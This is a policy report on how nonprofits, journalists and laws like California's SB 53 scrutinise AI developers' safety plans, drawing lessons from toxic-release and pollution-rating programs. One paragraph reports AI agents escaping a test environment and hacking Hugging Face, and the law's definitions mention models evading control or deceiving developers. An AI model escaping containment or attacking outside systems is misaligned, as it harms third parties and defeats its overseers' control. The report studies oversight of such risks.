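# Public and civil-society scrutiny of AI developers' published safety plans

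## What are the published safety plans, and who checks them?

A published safety plan describes how an AI developer identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. These are risks of very large-scale harm, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or running cyberattacks without supervision. Most firms call their plan a framework or a policy. The plans come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

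Anyone can read the plans, and a small community of nonprofits, academics and journalists grades them, tracks changes to the text and reports on firms that seem to have broken their commitments. This scrutiny has no legal force. When it works, it works through reputational pressure, because firms expect customers, investors, staff, neighbors or politicians to react against them if their conduct looks bad in public. The usual precedent is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a US database in which thousands of industrial plants report their toxic releases every year, and which campaigners and journalists have used. AI seems quite different because there are few firms, and their plans are prose that someone has to interpret. Whether reputational pressure can substitute for a regulator under those conditions depends first on what the plans contain and how the law already treats them.

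### What a plan contains

The core of most plans is an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the firm will put certain protections in place before it goes further.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve safety plans and quotes from OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help toward creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches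 a further threshold, Critical, at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

To keep that promise, someone has to decide which threats matter, whether the test results amount to meaningful help, and when the remaining risk is small enough. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and the company makes the other decisions too. All twelve plans describe some kind of accountability, but this is often only an intention to explore oversight by a board or an outside party, and the developer still makes the decision.

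The plans are broadly similar but differ a good deal in the details. METR found that the most common risk categories are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research (models that speed up the building of better models). Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere's plan is closer to ordinary product safety, and covers insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Eleven of the twelve plans cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, the exceptions being those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia.

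Nine published safety plans give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The plans from Amazon, Naver and xAI cover only release, those from Magic and Nvidia cover only development, and Cohere's commits to neither kind of pause.

Even where a commitment exists, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the company has kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' plans, attributes this to vague wording, which makes it hard to predict what a company would do or judge whether its planned response would be enough. For example, OpenAI uses the word "sufficiently", so two honest readers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the company had met its own standard.

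### From voluntary promise to legal duty

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, though no law required it. The plans have changed since then. In November 2026, METR's running archive, *Published company policies*, listed Anthropic's plan at version 3.4. That is the ninth version listed, and five of the nine date from 2026.

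The voluntary phase peaked in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and so agreed to publish a plan for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. The last full count dates from December 2025, nineteen months after the summit, and the twenty signatories fall into three groups in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

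| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a plan (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing governance practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no plan (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

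Twelve of the twenty firms that publicly pledged, in front of governments, to publish a safety plan have done so. That is a decent rate for a pledge with no penalty, though several of the twelve had good reason to publish anyway, and three already had plans by August 2024, when METR first compared them. Some large developers never signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best known, are not in the table.

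California turned the promise into a legal duty on its second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Among other things, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called this requirement technically infeasible. Newsom then convened an expert working group, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

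The legislature's reason, given in the act's opening findings, was that although the major developers had already made safety plans an industry practice, not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires only "large frontier developers" to publish a plan (the enacted text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Later fine-tuning and other modifications count toward the total. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

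The act has no register of covered firms and no enrollment process. Each company applies the tests to itself, so any list of names is partly inference. OpenAI (2026) treated itself as covered in May, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California's act and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its internal practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI very probably meet both tests too, judging by the size of their models and revenues. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia far exceed the revenue threshold, but it is less certain that each has trained a model above the compute threshold. Among the firms with published plans, five are therefore likely to be covered and three more may be. The number is small because only a few well-funded firms have access to computing power on this scale, according to the legal site Lawfare.

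A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its plan. The plan has to describe the firm's approach to ten topics, among them:

- how it sets capability thresholds and checks whether a model has reached them
- what safeguards follow, and how it reviews them before release or heavy internal use
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights
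- how it responds to serious incidents
- how it handles risks from using its own models internally, including a model that gets around the firm's oversight.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

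The developer must review its plan every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the revised plan and a justification for the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this summary in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that developers usually publish with a model.

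Firms may black out parts of these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large frontier developers, about whether they are following their plans. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

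A large frontier developer that fails to publish, makes a banned statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a firm that just crosses the revenue line, and a negligible share for Google. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report with each model, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

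The act's omissions matter most for outside scrutiny. No official approves a plan before or after publication, and the act sets no minimum for what a plan must achieve. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators shortly before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A firm has to explain its approach to thresholds but doesn't have to choose sensible ones. According to the same analysis, lawmakers had already dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

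Once breaking a plan can cost a developer money, a cautious lawyer will prefer a plan that is hard to break, and the easiest way to write one is to promise less or to promise it vaguely. The ban on misleading statements doesn't do much to prevent this, because a modest plan can be truthful. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, but that California's false-advertising law may still apply to what firms publish under it.

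### Has California changed the law since?

The first big test came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state considered the intrusion to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain why. It includes loss of control over a model only if that causes death or bodily injury. The only other qualifying incidents are a theft of weights that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The legislature had narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm while amending the bill. Wiener now says Newsom should have accepted the original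 bill.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen the act, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Legislators then had little more than a week before their session closed on 31 August.

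California passed two related laws. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The laws organize a market for auditors, but by Xinhua's account neither gives anyone the job of approving a safety plan.

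SB 53 appears unchanged as of early December 2026. Lawmakers were still calling for further safeguards at a hearing in October (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treated the level of detail in the plans as a choice California had yet to make, and listed better incident reporting among the things the state still needs. The next scheduled opportunity to revise the act is 1 January 2027, the deadline for the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of who the act covers. Those changes would need the legislature's approval.

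### The three jobs of a reviewer

Full regulator review has three parts: a public body can demand information about a plan, judge whether the plan is adequate, and order changes.

Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the office sees information that outsiders do not. But the developers write the summaries, and the act does not let the office demand the test results behind them.

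SB 53 does not assign anyone to judge whether the safety plans are adequate. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it is not required to review the plans. The Attorney General can make a firm pay a penalty for breaking its plan, but the act provides no way to order a firm to write a better one.

Anyone may judge a plan, including by rating it (giving it a score or grade against stated criteria). But outside groups depend on what firms publish and what insiders are willing to reveal, and they can compel firms to act only through reputational pressure.

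Outside scrutiny can substitute for regulator review only if it does all three jobs well enough by itself, because strength in one job cannot make up for failure in another. An expert grade is of little use if the firm has left alarming test results out of its report, or if it changes nothing in response to the grade. A weaker claim is that scrutiny complements regulator review, meaning that it does some of the jobs better when a regulator also acts. For instance, a watchdog might notice that a system card omits a test the firm's plan requires, and the Attorney General might then sue. Since no state office is assigned to compare firms' conduct with their plans, a case under SB 53 would quite likely have to begin with an outsider or an employee spotting the gap.

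## What did public data on thousands of plants achieve?

The Toxics Release Inventory owes its reputation to a 46 percent drop, by 1999, in the toxic releases that American plants reported, even though the economy was growing fast. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory, called it "one of the most effective environmental programs ever legislated by Congress", according to Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure* (2003).

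The inventory requires plants to report their pollution but doesn't limit it. Later research indicates that disclosure probably did cut pollution, but much of the near-halving in reported toxic releases seems to have had other causes, and part of the reported drop may not have been real. The inventory is therefore weaker evidence that outside scrutiny could restrain AI developers than it would be if publicity alone had nearly halved releases.

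### From Bhopal to a public database

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked 40 metric tons of a poisonous chemical called methyl isocyanate. The leak killed about 2,000 people and injured another 100,000. Soon afterwards, a pesticide release in West Virginia sent 150 people to the hospital. Lori Snyder, a Harvard researcher who later published as Lori Bennear, describes both accidents in the EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of an agency workshop.

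Nobody in the United States tracked toxic releases systematically at the time, and people often didn't know which chemicals a local plant used. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which was mainly meant to prepare towns for chemical accidents. The inventory of toxic releases was a hasty compromise added to that effort, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution*. Manufacturers successfully lobbied to limit which chemicals and plants it covered, to avoid reporting how much of each chemical they used, and to be allowed to estimate their releases by methods they could change without notice. EPA at first saw the inventory as burdensome paperwork.

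A manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees must report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The thresholds for making and processing were higher in the first two years. The plant fills in a separate form for each chemical, listing the pounds it released into air, water, land and underground wells, and the pounds it sent off site for recycling or disposal.

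EPA published the first data in 1989. They covered 22,000 facilities and around 6 billion pounds of toxic substances.

### One refinery's million pounds

In 2003, a Chevron oil refinery in Contra Costa County, California, reported nearly one million pounds of toxic emissions. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) uses the refinery to show how a figure that a company reports can become a public problem for it.

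The refinery's forms went into the national database, which EPA publishes about a year and a half after the reporting year ends. Anyone can then add up each plant's chemicals and rank the plants by total pounds. Campaign groups did this routinely. The Public Interest Research Group and its state affiliates listed the worst polluters in a state or region, and Environmental Defense ran a website, Scorecard, where people could look up plants in their own community. These lists were informative partly because pollution was concentrated. In 1999, 50 of the 21,000 reporting facilities accounted for 31 percent of all releases.

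Most people, though, probably saw the data in a newspaper. Bui and Mayer (2002), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, counted more than 430 stories in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995. In one of them, the *Los Angeles Times* listed the "Leaders in Toxic Releases" with each plant's name and address and the health effects of its chemicals. Within two days of the data's publication, local newspapers ran five articles featuring the Chevron refinery as one of the top polluters in the Bay Area, and ten more followed between 2004 and 2008. By 2009 the refinery had halved its emissions.

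Chevron also had a refinery in Jackson County, Mississippi, which reported slightly higher emissions in 2003. Newspapers did not cover its emissions between 2003 and 2008, and by 2009 it had cut them by only 7 percent.

This story proves very little because it involves only two refineries, and they answer to different state regulators. To find out whether publicity made the difference, researchers had to study many more plants and the people who were supposed to pressure them.

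### Did investors and neighbors care?

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied EPA's first release of the data, in June 1989. The more pollution a firm reported, the more likely journalists were to write about it. Hamilton also ran an event study, which estimates the effect of news on a share by comparing its return that day with the return expected without the news. Firms in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the first day. That is a small loss for a large listed company, but it suggests that investors learned something unfavorable from the data.

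Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the firms whose shares fell most on the day the information came out later cut emissions more than others in their industry. The losses may have prompted these cuts. But firms that looked surprisingly dirty in 1989 may also have had more cheap ways to cut emissions, so they might have improved more whatever their share prices did.

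Linda Bui also raised a statistical problem in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005). Event studies usually treat each firm's result as separate evidence. Here the pollution data for every firm came out on the same day, so anything else that moved a whole industry's shares that day would look like a reaction to the data. After correcting for this, Bui found virtually no significant effect on the shares of petroleum companies, and the firms that reported to the inventory did about as well as those that did not. Her test covers only one industry, so it weakens Hamilton's result but does not overturn it.

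Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell, writing in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, describe a study they did with Anil Doshi of how plants responded when EPA added chemicals to the list. Privately held plants did better afterwards than plants belonging to publicly traded companies. One would expect the opposite if share prices were the main source of pressure. They also found that large plants had worse pollution trends than small ones where there were few other establishments nearby. They suggest that a dominant local firm can resist pressure from its neighbors.

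If people take news about pollution seriously, they should pay less for a house near a dirty plant. Bui and Mayer tested this in Massachusetts between 1987 and 1992, using price indexes based on repeat sales of the same houses. The first publication of the pollution data had virtually no effect on prices, and later cuts in pollution had no detectable effect. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than half a percent, even where pollution fell a lot. Prices did not respond in areas with high newspaper readership either. Plants did not cut pollution more in communities that were better placed to organize against them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that local activism drove the national decline.

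A later study with finer data did find that home prices reacted. In 2000, EPA published figures for seven more industries, including coal and oil power plants, and the reported national total nearly tripled to 7.3 billion pounds. The plants had already been polluting, so only the public information about them changed, which makes this a much cleaner test. *Toxic Assets* (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, 2018) used records of millions of home sales and found that prices dropped soon after EPA published the figures, but only within a few miles of the plants and mainly near the most toxic ones. Bui and Mayer had used averages for whole zip codes, which could easily hide such a local drop.

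So neighbors do notice, at least when the news is bad enough and the plant is close enough. It is less clear why this should matter to the company that owns the plant. Bui and Mayer point out that a fall in house prices hurts the homeowners, and that a company that wants to expand may even benefit from cheaper land.

### Did newspapers make plants cleaner?

Campa's main study covers 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and about 1,500 local newspapers. Campa calculated a newspaper density for each plant by dividing one by the distance in miles to each newspaper within 20 miles, then adding the results. A newspaper 5 miles away adds 0.2, and one 20 miles away adds 0.05. The score measures the threat of coverage, which could affect a plant's behavior even if no article appears.

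Campa found that among plants in the same industry group, county and year, those with more newspapers nearby had lower emissions. Raising newspaper density around a plant from the 5th percentile to the 95th would lower its emissions by 15 percent. The effect was largest in industries that sell mostly to consumers, who can switch to other companies. Campa found no sign that companies moved emissions to plants with fewer newspapers nearby.

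Places with several newspapers may differ from places with one in ways that also affect pollution, but Campa tested for this and judged it unlikely to explain the result. The overall effect is modest. Without any newspapers near any plant, total emissions would have been 3 percent higher, or 11 percent higher among plants making consumer goods. Three percent is far less than 46 percent, though it measures only the effect of local newspapers, and disclosure may have worked in other ways too.

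### How much of the fall did disclosure cause?

Nobody knows exactly, because nobody was measuring toxic releases before plants had to report them. There is no "before" to compare with the "after".

Bui tried to get around this by linking oil refineries' reports to confidential census records on what each refinery bought, produced and spent on pollution control. The refineries had become cleaner, and they hadn't done it by switching to unlisted chemicals or making different products. But their toxic releases were lower when they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, and also depended on how strict the local rules for those pollutants were. A good part of the improvement therefore looks like a by-product of conventional regulation. A refinery that cleans its exhaust to meet a legal limit on one pollutant will often remove some of the others too.

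Bui found that refineries released less pollution, relative to their size, in states that had gone further with their own toxics rules, for instance by setting statewide goals for reductions. She thinks the most likely way the inventory cut pollution was that state and local governments used its data to regulate more strictly. If she is right, the inventory, the best-known case of regulation by publicity, worked largely by helping regulators.

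At the same time, some firms joined a voluntary EPA program and agreed to cut their releases of certain chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies' own explanations are mixed. Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan, in the same EPA proceedings as Snyder, cite a survey in which more than half of corporate leaders acknowledged that pressure from community activists had affected their companies. In another survey, the reasons plants most often gave for cutting their releases were regulatory compliance and employee health.

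Kraft, Abel and Stephan also compared states, using data on 11,353 plants from 1991 to 1997. The share of a state's population that belonged to conservation groups was the best predictor of how many plants cut releases relative to how many increased them. This is some of the better evidence that public pressure reduces releases. But states with many conservationists may also have tougher environmental agencies, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

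### How much of the fall was real?

A serious problem with the reporting thresholds is that a small drop in chemical use can remove a plant's releases from the database. Suppose a plant uses 10,200 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 4,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,900. It is now below the 10,000-pound threshold and no longer has to report, so its recorded releases fall by 4,000 pounds when its actual releases fell by only 100.

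Snyder estimated the size of this effect in Massachusetts, where the state makes plants report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. In the worst case, about 40 percent of the apparent decline in the state was an artifact of the thresholds. If the same share applied to the whole country, which is a stretch, a 46 percent fall would shrink to about 28 percent. When Snyder sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, the missing releases could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45 percent of the time. A campaign group that published such a ranking in good faith could easily have criticized the wrong plants.

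The figures that plants reported were often unreliable. Many were estimates based on production levels, and a plant could lower its reported releases by changing how it calculated them. Bui describes the data as "riddled with errors", with some plants reporting total releases smaller than the sum of their parts. The first year's data, the natural baseline for long-term comparisons, are especially unreliable. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later checked whether the first digits of the reported numbers followed the pattern found in most real data. Moulton and colleagues report that for some chemicals they did not, which suggests that plants were using rules of thumb.

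Even an accurate figure in pounds does not measure danger. The inventory includes arsenic, mercury and dioxin, but also chemicals that are fairly harmless in small amounts. A pound released in Manhattan reaches far more people than one in rural Oklahoma. A plant that replaces a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one will look better in the data while becoming more dangerous. Plants can also switch to chemicals that are not on the list, although the refineries Bui studied did not.

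Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, compared two ways state governments used the data. Some passed on the raw figures for plants in their state. Those plants released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to people's health hardly changed. Other states processed the data and published analysis that people could understand, which did reduce health risks. The raw figures seem to have led plants to cut whatever was heaviest, and someone with expertise had to work out which releases were most harmful to get plants to cut those instead.

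The inventory probably reduced pollution somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have caused the whole 46 percent. It was also cheap compared with conventional regulation, so even a modest effect may have been worthwhile.

### The inventory today

The inventory has lasted almost four decades. The Clinton administration extended it to more chemicals and industries, and the George W. Bush administration tried to reduce it in 2006. EPA (2025) published preliminary data for 2024 from more than 21,000 facilities, about as many as in the first release.

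People can still disagree about what public data mean. In August 2025 the agency announced its analysis of the 2023 data in a press release titled *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (EPA, 2025). Borst (2025) covered the same analysis for E&E News under a headline about pollution climbing in the first years of President Biden's term. Both were right, because plants released 3.35 billion pounds in 2023, 21 percent less than a decade earlier but about 10 percent more than in 2021. Any reader could check both headlines in a minute or so because the figures were public.

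Processed information is more useful but less certain to stay public. The EPA has also long published estimates of the cancer risk from air pollution, which communities have used for decades to hold polluters accountable. In 2026, Mulkey reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the estimates were missing.

### Plans instead of pounds

The inventory's entries have faults, but they are quantities, and every covered plant reports in the same units every year. A volunteer with a spreadsheet can therefore rank thousands of plants in an afternoon and see which ones have improved. The plans that other laws require firms to write are harder to compare, because they are text, often kept on site, and two plans may have little in common. A reader also has to judge whether a plan is any good and whether the firm is following it.

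AI safety plans are text too. They are public, which is an advantage, but they contain nothing like a yearly total of pounds released. Their closest American precedent is probably a less famous program than the inventory. Like the inventory, that program grew out of Bhopal, but there the public wanted to see the plans themselves.

In 1990, Congress told EPA to require Risk Management Plans from facilities with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The plans, due by June 1999, had to cover the facility's recent accidents, its worst possible accident, and how it would prevent and respond to accidents. Supporters had some reason for optimism, because New Jersey already had a similar program, and within three years 80 percent of the state's water treatment plants had reduced or eliminated their stocks of chlorine gas.

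EPA wanted to treat the plans like the inventory. In its 1996 rule, it said people should be able to get them electronically, so they could build databases and compare companies nationwide. The worst-case scenarios would have been especially easy to compare, because each included the number of people at risk. The scenarios eventually showed that accidents at about 125 facilities could each endanger at least a million people.

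Industry first objected that the scenarios were unrealistic and would frighten people. Then, at the first meeting of an EPA committee on how to publish the plans, a DuPont official raised the danger of terrorism. The subject had hardly come up before. The word "terrorist" appears once in 32 pages of official discussion of comments on the 1996 rule. But the subject soon dominated the debate. At the committee's request, a consulting firm studied the risk and concluded that putting the scenarios online would double the risk of an attack on a chemical facility, but that it would still be very small. Critics replied that doubling meant little when nobody knew the original risk, since no such attack had ever happened.

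Congress largely sided with the industry and restricted access to the worst-case scenarios. To see them, people have to visit one of 55 federal reading rooms, where they may not make mechanical copies, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, EPA took the rest of the plans off its website. Beierle called the result "far from the TRI model". The public could learn that about 125 facilities each threatened a million people, but journalists and campaigners had no national database for singling out the worst ones.

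The security argument had some merit, since a searchable list of the places where an accident would kill the most people could help someone who wanted to cause one. Detailed AI test results might similarly help someone build a weapon, and SB 53 lets developers redact parts of their documents for that kind of reason. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a firm is hiding something dangerous or just embarrassing.

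The argument over the chemical plans has gone back and forth ever since:

| Date | Public access to chemical accident information |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone may ask a facility for information about its chemical hazards, and it must answer within 45 days |
| 2019 | EPA repeals this right, citing security |
| 2024 | EPA restores it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, and puts some information online in a Public Data Tool |
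| April 2025 | EPA takes the tool offline |
| February 2026 | EPA proposes to abolish the right to ask and to provide a more limited online tool |

In its latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA concedes some of the critics' points, including that the reading rooms are few and generally far from the communities at risk. It also cites the Toxics Release Inventory as evidence that the government can publish information about facilities and chemicals without creating new security risks. EPA expects the change to save facilities the $12.8 million a year that answering requests would have cost them.

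The watchdog group EDGI (2026) objected that this cost is negligible next to the facilities' revenues. It also complained that EPA had removed the old tool about ten months before seeking public comment on the new rule, which left people to comment without the information at issue. Chemical accidents that hurt or killed people have risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years, according to *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* (Gross, 2026). There is no good way to tell whether better public access would have prevented any of them. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) federal regulatory agenda lists the rule as a proposal.

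Under the proposal, people could look up a facility's chemicals, past accidents, emergency arrangements and scheduled exercises. They could search by county or facility name, but the tool would no longer have a map. People who wanted to know more could ask the local emergency planning committee, although by EPA's count about a third of these committees are inactive or of unknown status.

The list does not include the facility's accident prevention program, the part a reader would most need to judge the plan. The proposal would also end a 2024 requirement that a facility tell neighbors, if they ask, when it has decided not to close a gap between the standards it was built to and current ones.

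## Does public rating work on a small group of named firms?

The Toxics Release Inventory covers more than 21,000 facilities, whereas SB 53 probably covers five to eight companies. Past ratings of a few named firms are a better guide to what publicity can do to so small a group. An Indian nonprofit graded 28 paper mills, the government of British Columbia published a list of polluters that included the province's pulp mills, and the charity Oxfam scored ten food companies.

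All three efforts seem to have had some effect, but the two with decent evidence of changed conduct concerned measurable pollution. Oxfam graded companies on their policies, which is much closer to grading AI safety plans, and those policies improved much more than the companies' conduct did.

### India's paper mills

The Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), one of India's best-known environmental groups, began its Green Rating Project in 1997 to make up for weak regulators. Its first rating of the paper industry covered all 28 mills that could produce more than 100 tons a day, which together made 59 percent of the country's pulp and paper. It left out more than 500 smaller mills.

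CSE sent the mills detailed questionnaires about everything from their raw materials to the disposal of their products. Inspectors checked the answers against other data, including records from local regulators, and each mill could review its profile before publication. CSE then scored every mill from 0 to 100 and awarded it up to five "leaves". A score of 15 earned one leaf and a score of 75 earned all five. Manmohan Singh, who later became prime minister, announced the results in July 1999, and every major Indian daily covered the event.

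*Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?* (Powers, Blackman and colleagues, 2008) followed the 22 mills that CSE rated again in 2004. It covered suspended solids in the mills' wastewater and chemical oxygen demand, which reflects how much organic matter the water contains. The mills were getting cleaner anyway, so the researchers estimated what would have happened without the rating, allowing for changes in technology, prices and regulation.

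For a typical mill with one leaf, suspended solids per ton of product fell by 65 percent between 1996 and 2003, and would have fallen by 46 percent without the rating. The mill was therefore discharging about a third less solids per ton in 2003 than it otherwise would have. Chemical oxygen demand fell by 63 percent, compared with 54 percent without the rating, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rating did not make mills with two or three leaves clean up any faster.

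Only about seven of the 22 mills had one leaf, so this is a finding about very few firms, though it held when the researchers left out each mill in turn. The study uses Indian fiscal years, which end in March, and counts fiscal 1999 as the first year after disclosure. The steepest drop came in that year, which ended more than three months before CSE published anything, so publicity can't have caused it directly. The mills had known since January 1998 that CSE was collecting data on them, so they may have cleaned up in anticipation, or because their managers learned something from the questionnaires. It is also possible that some mills earned one leaf because CSE assessed them in a bad year, and that they would have recovered anyway.

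However, the study may have missed part of the effect. Five of the original 28 mills, including three ranked between 24th and 26th, closed permanently before the second rating. Environmental protests were an important reason for at least two of the closures. Mills in wealthier districts also cut suspended solids more after the first rating, which suggests that residents, or the regulators who answered to them, made some use of the rating.

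### British Columbia's list of polluters

A government can fine the firms it names, which a nonprofit cannot, so researchers can use a government's list to compare the effects of shame and punishment. In July 1990 British Columbia's environment ministry began publishing a twice-yearly list of industrial sites and municipalities. One part named those significantly out of compliance with their permits and gave the reasons. The other named those the ministry considered a pollution concern, even if they were obeying the law.

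*Incentives for Pollution Control* (Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante, 1999) covers 15 of the province's pulp and paper mills from 1987 to 1996. These mills faced 126 prosecutions over the decade, but only 17 ended in a fine. In December 1990 the province also tightened its pollution limits. For coastal kraft mills, which make pulp chemically, the limit on biological oxygen demand (another measure of organic pollution) fell from 30 kilograms per tonne to 7.5. All mills had to meet the new limits by 1994.

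The study's estimates of how much each measure cut one mill's daily pollution were:

| | Biological oxygen demand | Suspended solids |
|---|---|---|
| One appearance on the out-of-compliance list | 1,111–1,164 kg | 1,225–1,261 kg |
| Stricter limits | 3,800–4,511 kg | 1,291–1,909 kg |
| For comparison: average daily discharge | 10,479 kg | 8,687 kg |

Being named cut organic pollution by about 11 percent of the average discharge, and the stricter limits cut it by around 40 percent. The two effects look closer for suspended solids. But the limits applied every year, while a listing had a clear effect only in the year it happened.

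Fines reduced pollution less than the list did. Doubling the average fine would have cut a mill's organic pollution by about 1.3 percent of its legal limit, compared with 6.3 percent for one more listing. This is limited evidence that publicity works better than fines, because these fines were so small that a large company would hardly notice them. The 17 fines totaled C$582,400, or about C$34,000 each, in an industry that produced some C$4 billion worth of pulp and paper a year.

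With 15 mills, it is also hard to separate the effects of a list that began in July 1990 from those of limits the province announced five months later. The researchers could separate them only because mills appeared on the list in different years and came under the new limits at different times. Some mills evidently tolerated the embarrassment, since two appeared on seven of the thirteen lists. Foulon and colleagues concluded that publicity is useful but cannot necessarily replace enforcement.

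The "of concern" part of the list worked less well. Reasons for listing a mill included bad smells, frequent spills and a landfill that attracted grizzly bears. The researchers judged that being listed there had no effect on a mill's pollution. Companies complained that they were listed despite obeying their permits, and that regional offices applied the criteria subjectively and inconsistently. The ministry dropped this part of the list in 1994. A low grade for an AI safety plan resembles an "of concern" listing more than an "out of compliance" one, because it usually rests on an expert's judgment that a lawful plan is not good enough.

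### Ten food companies and their promises

Between February 2013 and April 2016, Oxfam's Behind the Brands campaign scored ten food and beverage companies: Associated British Foods, Coca-Cola, Danone, General Mills, Kellogg, Mars, Mondelez, Nestlé, PepsiCo and Unilever. It compared their commitments on land, women, farmers, workers, climate, transparency and water. At the start, seven of the ten scored 31 percent or less. By the end, none scored below 36 percent, according to Oxfam's *Ten of the world's biggest food and beverage companies battle to improve*.

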